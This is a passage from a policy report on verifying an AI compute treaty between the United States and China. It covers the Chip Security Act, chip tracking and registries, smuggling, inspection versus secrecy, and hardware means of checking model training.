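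Only two of their ten methods check how customers use computing power. In one, an exporter compares a customer's declared purpose with its known business, a method they rate as low in effectiveness. In the other, an auditor examines how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer. Neither would show whether a customer had trained a forbidden model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for readiness and finds the same imbalance. Site inspections and power monitoring are usable now, and chip registries and location checks need only engineering. But the mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and data traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically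 tested it against owners trying to fool it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to mandate it for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

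Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package for the bill to become law, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The requirement could be strict or weak. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three ways to comply: site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips. A company willing to smuggle chips would probably also sign a false statement. The bill would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off.

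The chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later conduct supports him. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology.

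All of this would give Washington information about chips outside the United States but give Beijing none about American data centres. A treaty could use the same technology, but it would need a different arrangement for sharing the results.

### How the controls could make verification harder

A registry is practical because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, but the chip ban encourages China to build a separate supply chain. Chips made for Huawei in Chinese factories won't appear in Nvidia's or TSMC's records. To count them reliably, outsiders would need Beijing's permission to place monitors in those factories. Ansari warns that any system that depends on concentrated manufacturing will weaken as production spreads.

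Scher and colleagues would put monitors in every factory that makes AI chips and halt production at any factory that could not be monitored. The tool controls make this easier by limiting how many Chinese factories can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the secret data centre it supplied. Eastland reports that the latest version of the MATCH Act would require toolmakers to ask for American permission to service restricted machines, rather than ban the work, so ASML's engineers would still see some of the machines on repair visits. The tool controls therefore probably make counting chips easier for now, although the chip ban makes future counting harder.

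Smuggled chips create a different problem, because a company that declared them could expose its suppliers, invite American sanctions and perhaps lose the chips. Smuggling has probably brought in only a small share of China's chips, but 50,000 smuggled ones spread across five ordinary buildings would be near the limit of what satellites can find. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour the controls, accept that diverted chips would make a later agreement harder to verify.

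Governments could offer an amnesty. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to sell their chips or move them to monitored buildings, and the United States would give up little by promising not to punish past buyers once China could buy chips legally. Governments could also reward informants. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum, which an informant in China would probably need. If the treaty also tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to deal with hidden stocks only once, and the hidden chips would slowly wear out.

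Tracking devices could be the hardest part of the system to carry over into a treaty. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about location tracking in 2025, before any law required it. Foster now plans a stricter bill under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. If an American agency issued the licences, it might be able to shut down a Chinese data centre by refusing to renew them.

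Beijing has a technical reason to suspect such devices. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture the most serious threat from a hostile state, because it would affect a whole production run. The United States and its partners are best placed to add one to Nvidia's chips. Americans would have the same worry about a meter inside a Huawei chip.

### Inspection and military secrets

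An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps a rival to attack, even if the inspectors are honest. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many possible agreements fail because of this conflict between transparency and security. If a country can't reassure its rival without exposing itself, no level of inspection will satisfy both, even when both would be better off with a limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the arms races between the world wars, the Cold War and the disarmament of Iraq after 1991.

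The conflict could arise with AI under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. Its register would show each government where the other kept nearly all its AI chips. They argue that gathering chips in a few places would deter a country from breaking the treaty, because the chips would be easier to disable. A Chinese general could reasonably see the register as a list of targets. Inspectors might also learn about military models or commercial secrets. American companies might object as well. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

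The risk of exposing secrets depends on what the agreement limits. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they compute, but to verify a limit on training, someone has to examine the computations. A limit on the number of chips would therefore protect secrets better, though it would also restrict more civilian uses.

Under the early Cold War arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers by satellite, without inspectors. A similar compute agreement could cover only data centres visible from space. But smaller ones would be exempt, and satellite images can't show whether a large one is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

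Engineers have proposed ways to check training without revealing it, and Ansari reviews the main ones. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then repeat the training for a few of those intervals, and results that matched the saved copies would show that the developer had described the training honestly. To protect the model, inspectors would do this on a neutral computer that both countries trusted.

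Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with each AI chip. The processor would record how much computing the chip had done and erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. The designers recommend open-source parts that experts from any country could examine. The designers would also let a group of governments jointly approve the chip's operating licence, so that Washington could not withdraw it alone.

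An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so each country would probably want to cut open random samples. But the devices don't have to be impossible to defeat. Ansari compares them to the IAEA's methods, which are designed so that tampering leaves evidence. Altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a state. Koopmanschap and Barten mention equipment outside the chip that measures its power use and network traffic, which might also work on Huawei chips and older models. Each country could supply its own instruments, although nobody has yet shown that they would cover every case.

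These replies make the conflict between transparency and security look easier to resolve than it was for missiles, but they depend on devices that nobody has finished. Ansari cites one estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may be making enough of its own chips that the United States couldn't impose the devices by refusing to sell chips without them, and they would be installed only if Beijing chose to do so.
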